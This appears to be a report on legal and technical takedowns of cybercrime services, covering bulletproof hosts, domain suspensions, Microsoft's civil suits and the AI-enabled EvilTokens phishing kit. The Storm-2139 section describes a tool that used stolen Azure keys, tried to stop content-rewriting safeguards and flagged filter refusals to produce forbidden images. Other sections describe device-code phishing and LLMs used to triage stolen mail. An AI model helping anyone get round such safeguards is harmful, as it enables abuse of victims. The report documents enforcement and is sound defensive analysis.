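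Prosecutors say Virtualine didn't enforce the exceptions either. From January 2026, police in Germany, Canada and Australia, a US child protection centre and a victim's lawyer sent Virtualine notices that one customer's forum was selling sexual images of children. Virtualine kept the forum online and helped it build a new site.

On 27 October 2026 the Justice Department announced that it had seized virtualine.net. The seizure removed the site where customers learned about the service and paid for it, but it did not switch off their servers. The department said in its announcement that Virtualine was still hosting the forum's new site. Martin (2026), in *FBI seizes ‘bulletproof’ hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering*, notes that the department neither named the operators nor announced charges. The operators could open a new sales site under one of the five other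 names that prosecutors list for them.

Governments can also reach such a host through the data centres, network providers and banks it needs, some of which obey the law. In February 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia imposed sanctions on the host Zservers, which made it illegal for their companies to do business with it. Dutch police seized 127 of its servers the same week. Seizing a server stops whatever runs on it and gives police its data. But in another case Martin describes, the European Union imposed sanctions on the host Stark Industries, and a different company then took over its infrastructure.

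Defenders can also block a host's network addresses. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recommends caution, according to American Banker, because these hosts often place their servers among lawful ones. Cohen and Fogel found a black market for AI access on bulletproof hosting in the Netherlands. If a model provider blocked every request from such a network, it would cut off the resellers there, but possibly some honest customers too.

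### Mistakes and remedies

A domain takedown can do far more damage than the abuse it stops. In another of ICANN's examples, criminals have put a phishing page on a car dealer's site. The dealer also uses the domain for company email and several franchisees' pages, and the registrar can only suspend the whole domain. ICANN therefore advises the registrar to ask the dealer to remove the page by a deadline. Of 155 abuse cases that ICANN resolved and classified in the year to May 2026, only 12 involved a lawful domain that criminals had broken into.

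Taking over the domains of a shared service carries the largest risk of cutting off lawful users. In 2014 a US court let Microsoft take over domains belonging to No-IP, which gave people free addresses for reaching their home computers and cameras. Microsoft meant to block the malware traffic and let everything else through, but many lawful customers lost their connections before No-IP got its domains back.

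Errors could also spread to a customer's other domains. Realtime Register, a registrar in an ICANN working group, says the group is considering whether registrars that confirm abuse on one domain should have to check others linked to it. This would help against a criminal who buys 50 names at once. But a web designer may hold names for dozens of unrelated clients, so registrars should look closely at each name before suspending it.

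What the owner can do after a mistake depends on who made it:

| Who acted | What the owner can do |
|---|---|
| Registrar or registry | Appeal to the company, complain to ICANN or sue |
| Hosting firm, after a US copyright notice | Send a counter-notice. The firm normally restores the material in 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant sues |
| Hosting firm or platform, under its own terms | Appeal to the company. EU law generally entitles the customer to a statement of reasons |
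| Police or a company with a court order | Ask the court to change or cancel the order |

ICANN received 20 complaints about domain suspensions in February 2026, compared with 912 about abuse, and closed 14 of the 20 before contacting the registrar (ICANN, 2026). The low number may mean that mistaken suspensions are rare, or that owners don't know they can complain or don't expect it to help.

Even a successful appeal may come too late for a small business that loses its website and email for two weeks. ICANN's 2024 amendments require registrars to act promptly against abuse but set no deadline for restoring a domain suspended by mistake. Registrars could reduce the harm by immediately telling the owner why they suspended the domain and having a person review any appeal within a day. Criminals could also appeal, but they would have to explain evidence of abuse, such as a fake bank page.

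## Court orders and the Storm-2139 lawsuit

When a registrar or hosting firm won't act on a report, a company can ask a court to order that firm to act. American companies do this through civil suits, which they can start without waiting for the police or knowing who runs the service.

### How a civil takedown works

The company first maps the service's domains and servers, because the operators could rebuild from any it misses. It then sues the operators, calling them "John Does" if it doesn't know their names. It asks the court to keep the complaint secret ("under seal"), since operators who learned of it could move everything before an order took effect. Microsoft filed its *Complaint* (2019) against the North Korean hacking group Thallium under seal, naming the defendants as "John Does 1-2".

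At the same time, the company asks for a temporary restraining order, which a judge can grant before the defendants know about the case. The company must show that waiting would cause it immediate harm that money couldn't repair, and its lawyer must explain why the court shouldn't warn the defendants. The order normally lasts up to 14 days. After a hearing, the judge can replace it with a preliminary injunction, which can last until the case ends. The company also posts a bond, which can compensate a party that the order wrongly restrains.

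Anonymous criminals are unlikely to obey an American judge, so the useful orders bind other companies. In its June 2026 case against the Amadey and StealC malware, Microsoft asked the court to make registries and registrars hand over or disable the malware's domains, block changes to them and preserve their contents. Providers outside the United States have looked to their own governments for direction, according to *Cybercrime Disruption through Civil Litigation and Equitable Remedies* (Hogan-Burney and Ramsey, 2023), a defence of the method by a Microsoft manager and an outside lawyer.

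Once the domains have been transferred, the court unseals the case and the company notifies the defendants, usually through the email and messaging accounts they used for the service. The defendants generally have 21 days to respond. Meanwhile, the company uses discovery, the power to demand evidence, to get names, payment details and login records from registrars and email providers. This can take many months.

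If nobody responds, the company can ask for a permanent injunction and a default judgment, which is a ruling against a party that failed to appear. Judges sometimes grant only part of the request. In the case of Necurs, a spam botnet, the court made the injunction permanent but granted default judgment on only some of the claims, according to Justia's *Microsoft Corp. v. John Does 1-2*. Defendants occasionally do appear. Two Russians whom Google sued over a botnet in 2021 persuaded the judge to set aside their default by arguing that Google had not properly served them and that the court had no power over them. The judge later entered a default judgment against them, SDNY Blog reports.

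### From botnets to AI services

Microsoft first used this method in February 2010 against Waledac, a botnet that sent billions of spam messages. The suit covered 276 domains. Prince (2010) reported in *Microsoft Scores Court Victory Against Waledac Botnet* that a judge recommended default judgment that September and gave the defendants 14 days to object. No law had been written for such cases, but Microsoft lawyer Richard Boscovich told Brewster, in *The war on botnets*, that many laws passed for other purposes were "easily translatable".

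In 2011 US marshals carried out a civil order against the Rustock botnet by raiding hosting centres and seizing the servers. Later suits mostly targeted domains, and some courts appointed a monitor so that Microsoft could add an operator's new domains without filing another suit. The monitor in a case against the Russian hacking group Strontium served until March 2025, more than eight years after Microsoft sued.

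Since 2023 many of the targets have been businesses that sell tools or access to other criminals. The table draws on court records and Microsoft's history of its cases up to June 2026.

| Target | Year of suit | Known civil result | Arrests or sentences Microsoft lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waledac | 2010 | Default judgment recommended | None |
| Thallium | 2019 | Default judgment, permanent injunction | None |
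| Necurs | 2020 | Partial default judgment, permanent injunction | None |
| Storm-1152 (fraudulent accounts) | 2023 | Two injunctions | None |
| Fake ONNX (phishing kit) | 2024 | Seizure of 240 domains | Prison sentences in Egypt, February 2026 |
| Storm-2139 | 2024 | Seizure of a website | None |
| RaccoonO365 (phishing kit) | 2025 | Seizure of 338 domains | Arrests in Nigeria, December 2025 |

An injunction may do little to stop defendants abroad. The operators of Storm-1152, who were in Vietnam, used bots to create hundreds of millions of Microsoft accounts and sold them to criminals. According to Microsoft's law firm, Cahill (2024), they violated the first injunction, and Microsoft had to return to court in July 2024 for another.

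### Storm-2139

In late July 2024 Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' API keys to make forbidden images with DALL-E, an OpenAI model that Microsoft hosts on its cloud platform, Azure. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) gives the fullest account of the case, though no court has tested its allegations. The keys belonged to several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Microsoft's blog says the group collected exposed credentials from public sources, but the complaint says it is unknown how the group obtained all of the keys.

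The group used two programs, de3u and a reverse proxy. Customers ran de3u on their own computers, typed a description of an image and chose settings from a menu, so they didn't need to know how to program. De3u tried to stop Microsoft's system from rewriting risky requests, and it reported when a filter had refused one. It sent requests to the reverse proxy, which added the stolen keys and passed the requests to Azure. The proxy saved the finished images on a rented Amazon computer in Virginia and sent them back to the customer. Microsoft says the group made thousands of harmful images, many of them sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

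Microsoft divides the network into creators who wrote the tools, providers who adapted and supplied them, and users. The boundaries between these groups are loose. For example, SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Names Suspects in Lawsuit Against AI Hackers* lists the Iranian defendant, known as Fiz, as a provider, but according to the complaint, Fiz controlled the web page and code repositories for de3u.

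Microsoft cancelled and replaced the stolen keys, which, according to the complaint, ended the use of those credentials in September 2024. When it sued ten John Does in the Eastern District of Virginia on 19 December, Microsoft still wanted control of the group's website, aitism.net, and the names of its members. It also asked the court for faster discovery and the preservation of evidence, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures*.

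Virginia was a convenient place to sue because the registries for .net and .org are in Reston, and the Amazon computer was in the state too. Microsoft argued that the defendants had chosen to do business in Virginia by relying on these services. The court granted a restraining order and a preliminary injunction, and Microsoft took over aitism.net. The filings became public on 10 January 2025.

Members of the group reacted quickly, speculating in online forums about who the John Does were. Someone posted a link to what appeared to be Fiz's LinkedIn profile, and others published the names, contact details and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers. Several suspected members emailed the lawyers to blame one another. One message described a proxy with more than 3,500 users and named people who allegedly sold Azure keys. Teiss' *Microsoft sues cybercriminals for breaching Azure OpenAI platform* reports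 that the group also deleted some of its own web pages.

Microsoft calls this evidence of a "powerful deterrent impact". The suit frightened people and produced leads, although tips from rivals need checking, but this isn't proof that the people it frightened stopped. The group had reportedly also targeted OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Google, and losing one site wouldn't have cancelled any keys it held for those companies.

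On 27 February 2025 Microsoft filed the amended complaint, which named four men in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The company left a defendant in Austria unnamed and dropped its claims, for the time being, against one in Illinois to avoid complicating a possible criminal case. Microsoft said it was preparing to refer the case to police in the United States and abroad.

No judgment or arrest has become public since then. Law360's case-tracking page, *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024), reports only the seizure, and Microsoft's case history mentions no later result. Arrests can take a long time or stay secret, but nearly two years after the filing, no court has publicly ruled on whether Microsoft's legal claims are sound.

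### The seven claims

Microsoft relied on a provision of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, that covers accessing a computer without authorisation and causing damage and loss. A company that sues over financial harm must show at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Using a stolen key is a fairly clear case of unauthorised access. Damage is harder to show, because the Act defines it as harm to data, programs or systems, and a model that has made a forbidden image works just as well afterwards. In its complaint, Microsoft cites months of staff and legal costs and the value of the service the group took.

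Two claims come from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, though not from the part that covers takedown notices. The part at issue bans circumventing a technical lock on a copyrighted work, or supplying tools designed mainly for doing so. Microsoft says the work is its Azure software and the lock is its system of keys. Courts have disagreed about whether using someone else's valid password counts as circumvention. A federal court in New York decided in 2004 that it didn't, and one in California took the opposite view in 2010.

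Microsoft also argues that the group circumvented its content filters. This argument comes closer to treating a jailbreak as illegal in itself, but a court would have to accept that someone who gets a forbidden picture out of a model has gained access to the copyrighted software behind it. The law allows an award of $200 to $2,500 for each act, and Microsoft alleges at least 2,500 acts under each claim, which comes to between $500,000 and $6.25 million per claim.

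The trademark claim looks weak. Microsoft must show that people were likely to be misled about where the images came from or whether it approved of them. It argues that a hidden label in the image data named Microsoft as the source. But Microsoft's service made the images and added that label itself, and the group's software could strip it out. Trademark law fits a fake Microsoft login page much better. The label argument also wouldn't normally apply to chatbot text, which usually carries no such label.

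For the racketeering claim, Microsoft must show that a group carried out a pattern of certain crimes that injured its business or property. It alleges wire fraud and access device fraud, which covers stolen credentials. The claim offers triple damages and lets Microsoft sue people with different roles together. In the Amadey and StealC case, Microsoft used the same kind of claim to treat two separately developed kinds of malware as one conspiracy. The Supreme Court has held that crimes spread over a few weeks or months don't form a pattern unless there is a threat of more. Most of the dated events in the Storm-2139 complaint took place between July and September 2024, so Microsoft also argues that the group had done similar things before and would start again if it got more keys.

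The other two claims come from Virginia law, and both describe the theft reasonably well. Trespass to chattels means interfering with someone's property, in this case by using Microsoft's computers. Tortious interference means deliberately disrupting someone else's contract, and Microsoft says the group did this by draining customers' accounts.

Nearly all of these claims depend more on the stolen keys than on the images. In the complaint, Microsoft accuses three users, in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, of computer fraud, circumvention, trespass and interference, even though they apparently made nothing that broke its content rules. Microsoft left the defendant in Hong Kong out of the computer fraud claim. He had adapted the proxy for Google's cloud, using what seemed to be stolen Google keys. A company can sue over harm to its own systems, but not on behalf of other providers a criminal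 has stolen from.

### When a wrapper pays for its own account

The operators of a wrapper like Kriminal, who seem to have bought their own credit from xAI, are harder to sue on these grounds. No customer has lost a key or any money, so the interference and access device fraud claims do not apply. The trespass claim is weak because the operators paid for the computing.

A claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also becomes doubtful. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that people don't violate the Act merely by using information for a forbidden purpose if they were entitled to access it. A wrapper's operator could argue that the same reasoning applies to a paid account. But in 2016 a federal appeals court held that a company violated the Act by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop and tried to block it. A clear written ban could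 therefore give a provider a stronger case against an operator who returns under a new name.

The most obvious remaining claim is breach of contract. Microsoft's customer agreement forbids customers from getting around technical limits or using its products to offer hosting services to others. Microsoft quotes these terms at length in the Storm-2139 complaint but doesn't sue over them, presumably because the defendants gained access through other people's accounts. It did include a contract claim in its May 2026 suit against Fox Tempest, which sold criminals digital certificates that made malware look trustworthy. According to Internet Cases, Microsoft alleged that two defendants had opened more than 580 fraudulent accounts to get the certificates. A seller who opens AI accounts under false names could face a similar contract claim, and the false names could also support a fraud claim.

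A contract claim reaches the seller who accepted the terms, but usually not the seller's customers. A wrapper that pays its bills may also have cost the provider little, and a judge will want to see harm that money can't repair before ordering the seizure of a domain. Google showed such harm in its 2025 case against the operators of BadBox 2.0, a botnet of infected Android devices. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2025) accepted that the operators threatened the security of the internet and of Google's platforms. A model provider would probably have to rely on damage to its reputation and safety systems, or on evidence that the wrapper was helping criminals attack its other customers.

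The provider needs no court to close the account. A suit makes sense mainly if it also wants the seller's domain or identity.

### What the police can add

Police and prosecutors have powers that companies lack, such as searching homes and making arrests. To seize a domain or server, US investigators must show a judge probable cause to believe that it was involved in a crime. With a search warrant, they can also get any of a suspect's prompts that a model provider still has. Azure normally keeps prompts for up to 30 days, so investigators need to ask early for it to preserve a copy.

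The FBI has also used warrants to enter infected computers and disable malware without the owners' consent. Edgar (2024), in *Recent Botnet Takedowns Allow U.S. Government to Reach Into Private Devices*, calls these operations a success but finds the legal theory behind them frightening. Such warrants would be of little use against a wrapper, which doesn't need to infect anyone's computer.

Companies have had more legal options than prosecutors for taking down botnets. *Why Current Botnet Takedown Jurisprudence Should Not Be Replicated* (Lubin and Marinotti, 2021) explains that the Justice Department could get a civil injunction against a botnet only if the botnet was involved in fraud or illegal wiretapping, while Microsoft could rely on a much wider range of claims.

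Getting evidence from another country usually requires mutual legal assistance. A prosecutor drafts a request, and the Justice Department sends it to its counterpart abroad. Officials there check it against their own law and get a local court order if they need one. The evidence returns by the same route. The process often takes months. Countries that have joined the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime can ask one another to preserve data in the meantime.

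Bringing a suspect to the United States is slow even when the other country cooperates. The U.S. Department of Justice seized Upworksell.com, a site that helped North Korean IT workers use false identities, on 16 May 2024. Poland extradited the Ukrainian behind it seven and a half months later, on 31 December. Thai police arrested a suspected Russian hacker in November 2025, and the suspect first appeared before a US court the following June, according to iTnews' *US charges suspected Russian hacker with facilitating cyber campaign*. Microsoft, by comparison, had control of aitism.net within weeks of filing its suit.

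Of the four men named in the Storm-2139 suit, only the one in the United Kingdom lives somewhere with a working extradition arrangement with the United States. The United States has no extradition treaty with Iran or Vietnam, and it suspended its agreement with Hong Kong in 2020. The men could also be prosecuted at home, as members of the Fake ONNX group were in Egypt. A court there sentenced them to two to three years in prison, fifteen months after Microsoft's seizure.

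Civil and criminal cases can help each other, since discovery in a lawsuit may identify a suspect whom police can then arrest. The EvilTokens case, covered in the next section, combined the two. But a public lawsuit also alerts suspects, giving them a chance to destroy evidence. The Carnegie Endowment found that most companies don't know whether police use their tips and are reluctant to get drawn into criminal trials.

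### Objections to private enforcement

Lubin and Marinotti, two law professors at Indiana University, object that Microsoft uses temporary orders to get permanent results. Such orders are supposed to keep things as they are until a trial, but seizing a botnet's domains may permanently disable it on the first day. Hogan-Burney and Ramsey reply that many ordinary cases end without a trial, and that Microsoft spends months trying to identify and notify defendants before it seeks a final judgment. The Thallium and Necurs cases support their reply. The Storm-2139 case supports it less well, because Microsoft seized the website at the start and no public judgment has followed.

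The professors also doubt that judges can properly check a list of domains and servers when they hear from only one side. They point to the bonds in Microsoft's botnet cases, which ranged from $50,000 to $250,000. In the 2014 No-IP case, Microsoft's court order against an 18,000-computer botnet cut off nearly 5 million innocent addresses, by the Electronic Frontier Foundation's count. Divided among those addresses, a $250,000 bond would come to about five cents each.

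Hogan-Burney and Ramsey answer that federal judges decide complex technical disputes every day, that Microsoft supplies sworn evidence, and that defendants who think a bond is too low can contest it in court. That last point doesn't help No-IP's customers, who weren't defendants. Hogan-Burney and Ramsey blame the outage on a faulty technical fix and say Microsoft couldn't consult No-IP's owner beforehand because the owner seemed complicit. But when Microsoft settled with the owner in July 2014, it accepted that the owner had not been knowingly involved. Microsoft says it now consults governments, security researchers and infrastructure companies before it files.

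An opponent in court would also catch small errors. In the Storm-2139 complaint, Microsoft misspelled aitism.net as "atism.net" in the passage requesting an injunction over the domain. Microsoft already controlled the correct domain by then, so the error probably did no harm, but the same mistake in a first order could have affected a stranger's website.

Another objection is that private suits let companies set public priorities. Microsoft naturally chooses cases that protect its own customers and products, and it can present itself as a defender of the public while saying little about its own part in the problem. Here, stolen keys gave strangers access to an image model meant only for approved customers. Hogan-Burney and Ramsey see nothing unusual in a victim suing over its own injuries, and they argue that people would suffer while everyone waited for a better international system. This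 is a good reason to allow the suits, but it doesn't help the victims of services that no large company has a reason to sue.

CSIS's *Civil Takedowns* argues that only a few rich firms bring these cases because the company that sues pays for the lawyers and investigators, while most of the benefit goes to others. It recommends standard forms of evidence and a specialised court that could act faster. Lubin and Marinotti instead want more scrutiny, including independent experts to advise the judge, a chance for hosting firms to speak for their customers, and regular reports on whether the orders worked. A court could do some of both, for example by quickly granting an easily reversed order and hearing from an independent expert before making it permanent.

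## The EvilTokens takedown of September 2026

In September 2026 Microsoft and its partners got a court order against EvilTokens, the phishing kit that used AI to exploit stolen Microsoft 365 mailboxes. They seized its websites and disabled many of its other domains, and police in London arrested two men. Greig reports that this was the 40th court-authorised disruption by Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, and the first against what the company calls an "end-to-end AI-enabled cybercrime service".

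### What the kit did

Microsoft uses the name Storm-2992 for the people who developed and supported the kit, and doesn't connect them to any other known criminal group. They sold it through a Telegram bot, offered video tutorials, and gave cryptocurrency rewards for bringing in new customers, according to IntelFusions' *Microsoft disrupts AI phishing kit that hit 12,000 inboxes* (2026). For $1,500 plus $500 a month, a customer got 44 ready-made email themes, matching fake pages, and a dashboard for managing victims.

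A typical email was about an invoice or an expiring password. It led the victim to a page that showed a short code and asked them to enter it on Microsoft's real sign-in site. Microsoft offers such codes for signing in on devices without a proper keyboard, such as printers and smart TVs. When the victim entered the code, they approved a session the criminal had started, so the criminal got into the account without needing the password. Two-factor authentication didn't prevent this, because the victim completed it themselves.

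The criminal then had a token, a digital pass that kept the session open. Some customers used it to register a new device on the victim's account, sometimes within ten minutes, which gave them access that could survive a password change. Some also created mail rules to hide their own messages from the victim.

The AI tools were most useful after the break-in. A customer could ask a chatbot to summarise and translate the victim's email, find discussions of bank transfers, and work out who approved payments and whom those people trusted. Preset prompts covered common tasks, such as finding an organisation's "money movers". The chatbot could then suggest a fraud and draft the message in the name of a supplier or colleague. Microsoft told Greig that criminals used to need days or weeks to search a mailbox for such opportunities, and that EvilTokens did most of this within minutes.

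The operators had also used AI to write parts of the platform. That code would have kept working after a ban, but the chatbot needed a model every time a customer used it.

### Which company could cut off which part

The French security company Sekoia found that the mailbox tools used two kinds of model, according to a summary by Cisco's threat research group, Talos. Llama models scored each mailbox for how much money a criminal might get out of it, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini translated the emails. The tools produced three tailored fraud scenarios for each mailbox. The Llama models ran on servers belonging to Groq, an inference host unrelated to xAI's model Grok.

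Llama is an open-weight model, so Groq, which hosted it, could have cut the operators off, but Meta could not. The operators could then have moved to another host. OpenAI could have cut off their access to GPT-4o-mini if they bought it directly. If they bought it through a cloud company, that company would have had to act.

| Part of the service | Who could cut it off | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Telegram bots | Telegram | Customers can't buy or renew until the operators set up new bots |
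| Phishing pages on cloud platforms | Cloudflare, Vercel, Amazon | Links in emails already sent stop working |
| Websites and back-end domains | Registrars and registries | Customers lose their dashboards and any tokens stored only there |
| Mailbox scoring with Llama | Groq | Customers have to pick targets themselves until the operators find another host |
| Translation with GPT-4o-mini | OpenAI or a cloud company | Customers need another translation tool |
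| Stolen sessions | Microsoft or the victim's IT staff | Customers lose mailboxes they have already entered |
| Cryptocurrency income | Exchanges where the operators cash out | The operators can't spend the money held there |
| Development and repairs | Police, by arresting the operators | Nobody experienced is left to rebuild the service |

Cutting off the models would have slowed the fraud without stopping the break-ins. Revoking the stolen sessions helps people whose mailboxes are already compromised more, but it doesn't protect future victims.

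The model companies would have found the scoring easier to recognise as criminal than the translation, because a request to score a stranger's mailbox for financial exposure looks suspicious on its own. Translating an email about an invoice looks like ordinary office work, so to recognise the crime OpenAI would probably have had to notice that one account was translating the private mail of many unrelated companies.

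Sekoia's description dates from the spring, and the operators may have changed models before September. Microsoft confirmed that EvilTokens used several models but wouldn't tell Greig which companies besides OpenAI had supplied them. Groq isn't among the partners Microsoft named to reporters, so it is unclear whether Groq closed an account, found the operators had already left, or helped without publicity.

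### From the first reports to the arrests

According to ANY.RUN, which sells tools for analysing malware, EvilTokens was on sale by mid-February 2026 and Sekoia identified it in early March. Sekoia published its findings in two parts. SOCRadar's *EvilTokens* (2026) dates the second to 7 April. Microsoft also published a warning that month. By then Sekoia had counted about 500 addresses on Cloudflare's Workers platform and more than 1,000 phishing pages in all.

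Coinbase and Microsoft spent months identifying the people behind the service. In August Microsoft gave the Metropolitan Police information about its administrators. Microsoft also sued in a US federal court together with Health-ISAC, a non-profit through which healthcare organisations share information about cyber threats. The court issued an order on 15 September, according to *Microsoft and partners disrupt EvilTokens, a comprehensive cybercrime service for financial fraud* (Kapko, 2026). On 18 September police served warrants at two addresses in the London area, arrested two men aged 32 and 38, and seized their devices. Microsoft announced the operation on 22 September.

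Roberts (2026), in *Microsoft and Coinbase probe leads to arrest of crooks behind 'EvilTokens'*, puts the arrests on 11 September instead. Both 11 and 18 September were Fridays, and Greig reported on 22 September that the police carried out the warrants "last Friday", so the earlier date may come from a misunderstanding about which Friday the police meant. Kapko explicitly gives 18 September, which is probably correct.

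The difference matters because it determines whether the men were still free when the court issued its order. If they were, and Microsoft began taking over domains on the 15th, they had up to three days to notice and destroy evidence. Arresting them first would have avoided that risk, but might have warned anyone else who could move the service. The safest plan would have been to make the arrests and take the domains on the same day, as police did with LabHost. The public accounts don't explain why the dates differed or on which day each domain went offline.

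About six months passed between Sekoia's discovery and the court order. Some of that time went into finding the operators, and arresting them probably did more lasting damage than an early domain seizure would have. But the service's customers kept breaking into mailboxes in the meantime. OpenAI and Groq could have acted on Sekoia's findings from April without waiting for a court. If they closed accounts then, the service evidently survived. If they instead held back so that investigators could watch the operators, they accepted some harm to victims in return for better evidence.

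The case moved quickly after Microsoft went to the police, largely because the suspects lived in Britain and didn't need to be extradited. Police arrested the two men on suspicion of money laundering and making articles for use in fraud. English law counts software as an "article", so prosecutors can charge the maker of a phishing kit without proving who carried out each fraud. The police released both men on bail without naming them and were still investigating when Microsoft made its announcement.

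### Two counts of the domains

Kapko and Roberts both report that Microsoft seized 50 websites and disabled more than 175 domains, for a total of more than 225. Greig also reports 50 websites but only 150 additional domains, for a total of about 200. Greig may have used an earlier or rounded figure, or Microsoft may have disabled more domains as the operation went on. The larger count has better support because two sources report it, although both could have taken it from the same announcement.

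Either total is much smaller than the 1,000 phishing pages that Sekoia had found by April. Many of those pages were on Cloudflare's platform, so Cloudflare could remove them without a domain seizure. Kapko says the service used the 50 websites for its operations and the other domains as supporting infrastructure. This suggests that Microsoft aimed mainly at the systems that many phishing pages shared, as investigators did with LabHost, though confirming this would require the full list of domains.

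### What each partner did

Microsoft's customers were the victims, and the company could see break-ins on its own systems. It also paid for the lawsuit, and its investigators identified the two men. The partners gave police information about some of the kit's customers, and they identified and warned potential victims. The warnings mattered because seizing a domain doesn't end a session that a criminal has already opened.

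Health-ISAC joined the lawsuit. Healthcare was among the sectors with the most victims, along with construction, property, finance, wholesale distribution and higher education. A plaintiff whose members were broken into can help show a judge that the harm extends beyond Microsoft's business, but the reports don't describe what evidence Health-ISAC gave the court.

Coinbase traced payments from customers to the operators. TRM Labs mapped the service's wider finances and traced money towards the points where criminals could exchange it for cash. An exchange that knows its customers' identities may be able to name whoever withdrew the money. Neither company has made clear whether the tracing led to the two suspects or only supported evidence that Microsoft already had.

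*See No EvilTokens* (Daniel, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports that SpyCloud, a company that collects stolen data from criminal sources, also helped by supplying data on more than 8,700 compromised accounts. SpyCloud found victims' email domains in 79 countries. Many of these accounts are probably among the 12,000 inboxes that Microsoft counted, so the two account totals shouldn't be added together.

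The roles of the remaining partners are less clear. Cloudflare helped take the service offline, presumably by removing the pages on its platform. Shadowserver, a non-profit, often runs sinkholes and sends warnings to the owners of affected networks, so it may have done that here. Microsoft called OpenAI "an important partner" but did not tell Greig what OpenAI contributed. OpenAI may have closed the operators' accounts, or supplied their billing details and the requests they had sent. Those records would be valuable evidence, since the requests might contain the stolen emails and the operators' instructions for handling them.

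Microsoft's court filings, which were still sealed when the takedown was announced, refer to five more people who allegedly worked in support or used the service. Microsoft hasn't identified them. It described the two arrested men as the primary operators and said it believed others had helped them. If one of those helpers has a copy of the software, the arrests alone wouldn't prevent a relaunch under another name. A relaunched service would still need new domains, new model accounts and customers willing to trust it.

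Coinbase's *Consumer Protection Tuesday* adds that the operator had been signalling plans to extend the kit to Gmail and to Okta, whose software manages employees' logins. Gmail and Okta users may also have benefited from the takedown, if nobody else finishes extending the kit.

### How many people used it

A Microsoft spokesperson told Kapko that about 1,000 criminals used EvilTokens. Microsoft linked the service to more than 12,000 compromised inboxes at over 10,000 organisations, or roughly 12 inboxes per user. The average of 1.2 inboxes per organisation suggests that users usually broke into only one mailbox at each, then either used it to commit fraud or moved on to another organisation.

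Microsoft's *Unmasking EvilTokens* (2026) ranks the service among the top phishing-as-a-service platforms, a high position for one that had existed for seven months. But the ranking depends on what Microsoft can see, and EvilTokens attacked Microsoft accounts.

Nobody has a reliable total for the money victims lost. Microsoft linked 13 complaints filed with the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center to EvilTokens activity, and these victims reported losing about $1.7 million in total. Their average loss of about $131,000 isn't a fair estimate for all 12,000 inboxes, because many break-ins probably led to no payment and a company that loses a large sum is more likely to complain to the FBI. Microsoft considers $1.7 million a conservative figure because many victims never report a fraud and investigators can't always link a report to a particular kit.

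The average loss of $131,000 shows why customers would pay the subscription. Joining and paying the monthly fee for a year would cost $7,500, which one fraud of that size would cover about 17 times. A takedown that only doubled the price of such kits would therefore be unlikely to discourage a customer who expected to succeed even once.

### What the payments show

Coinbase traced about $1.1 million to the operators, in more than 1,000 deposits from over 700 cryptocurrency addresses. According to Roberts, the money arrived on the Tron blockchain between October 2025 and June 2026. A simple check compares this total with the joining fee:

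700 × $1,500 = $1,050,000

If each address belonged to one customer who paid the full joining fee, those fees would account for almost all of the money. The remaining $50,000 would cover only 100 monthly payments, or one for every seven customers, so hardly anyone would have renewed.

The number of deposits gives a somewhat different answer. Suppose there were exactly 1,000 deposits, each either a $1,500 joining fee or a $500 monthly fee. The only combination that adds up to $1.1 million is 600 joining fees and 400 monthly fees:

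600 × $1,500 + 400 × $500 = $1,100,000

By this calculation, there were fewer new customers than paying addresses, so at least 100 addresses must have paid only monthly fees. That could easily happen, because addresses are free to create and a customer can join from one and renew from another, or use a new one for every payment. Many people can also appear to pay from a single address if they withdraw money from the same exchange, and a group of criminals may share one subscription.

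Renewals still look low. If 600 customers had joined at a steady rate between mid-February and the end of June, and all had stayed, they would have made more than 1,000 monthly payments by then, rather than 400. Perhaps many tried the kit for a month and left, or most joined shortly before the tracing ended. Some may also have paid to addresses that Coinbase didn't find.

If the estimate is roughly right, about four-fifths of the traced income came from new customers, so scaring off new buyers would have hurt the operators more than losing existing subscribers. Deleting the Telegram shop, for example, would have cut off joining fees even while current customers kept using their dashboards.

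These calculations rely on one price list, and the reports disagree about prices. SC Media's *EvilTokens phishing service scales attacks 1,380% with AI integration* (2026) cites a finding by the security company Huntress that subscriptions ranged from $600 to $1,500. Roberts gives $100 to $300 a month, citing an investigator at Coinbase. That seems too low for the main product, because the average deposit was about $1,100, though customers may have paid for several months at once. The operators also sold extras, including a $500 program for browsing stolen accounts, and a payment for one of these would look the same as a monthly fee in the records.

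The traced payments began in October 2025, four months before Microsoft says EvilTokens launched. The operators may have had customers before the launch, or used the same wallets for an earlier product. If so, part of the $1.1 million didn't come from the service that later customers used.

Microsoft's estimate of 1,000 users doesn't quite fit the traced income either. If they had all paid $1,500 to join, the joining fees alone would have totaled $1.5 million. Some users could have joined after June, when the published tracing ends, and others could have shared an account or paid less. If the seized devices contain the service's customer database, investigators could explain the mismatch by matching each payment to an order. Police haven't described what they found on the devices.

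### The ARToken panel

Cisco Talos found a closely related service while investigating phishing aimed at one of its clients. The control panel was named ARToken. Like Kriminal's website, it sent its code to every visitor's browser, so Talos could study its features without logging in.

Talos connected ARToken to EvilTokens through several shared details. ARToken's phishing pages and control server exchanged the same kinds of messages, with the same field names, that Sekoia had described for EvilTokens. ARToken also used a setting that was specific to EvilTokens and isn't part of the standard for device codes. Both services put phishing pages on Cloudflare's platform under similar names and told customers through Telegram when they had captured a token.

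But ARToken encrypted its phishing code differently from EvilTokens and had more elaborate checks to keep out security scanners. A customer or partner may have modified the EvilTokens software, the same operators may have sold it under two names, or someone else may have copied the design. Talos shows convincingly that the software is related, but this is weaker evidence about who owned it.

ARToken customers could search all their stolen mailboxes at once for a keyword, send email as the victim, and open files on the victim's company network. They could also export tokens and share access with other criminals. Exported tokens work without the panel, so a domain seizure alone doesn't cut off customers who have them. Microsoft or the victim's organisation has to revoke the sessions.

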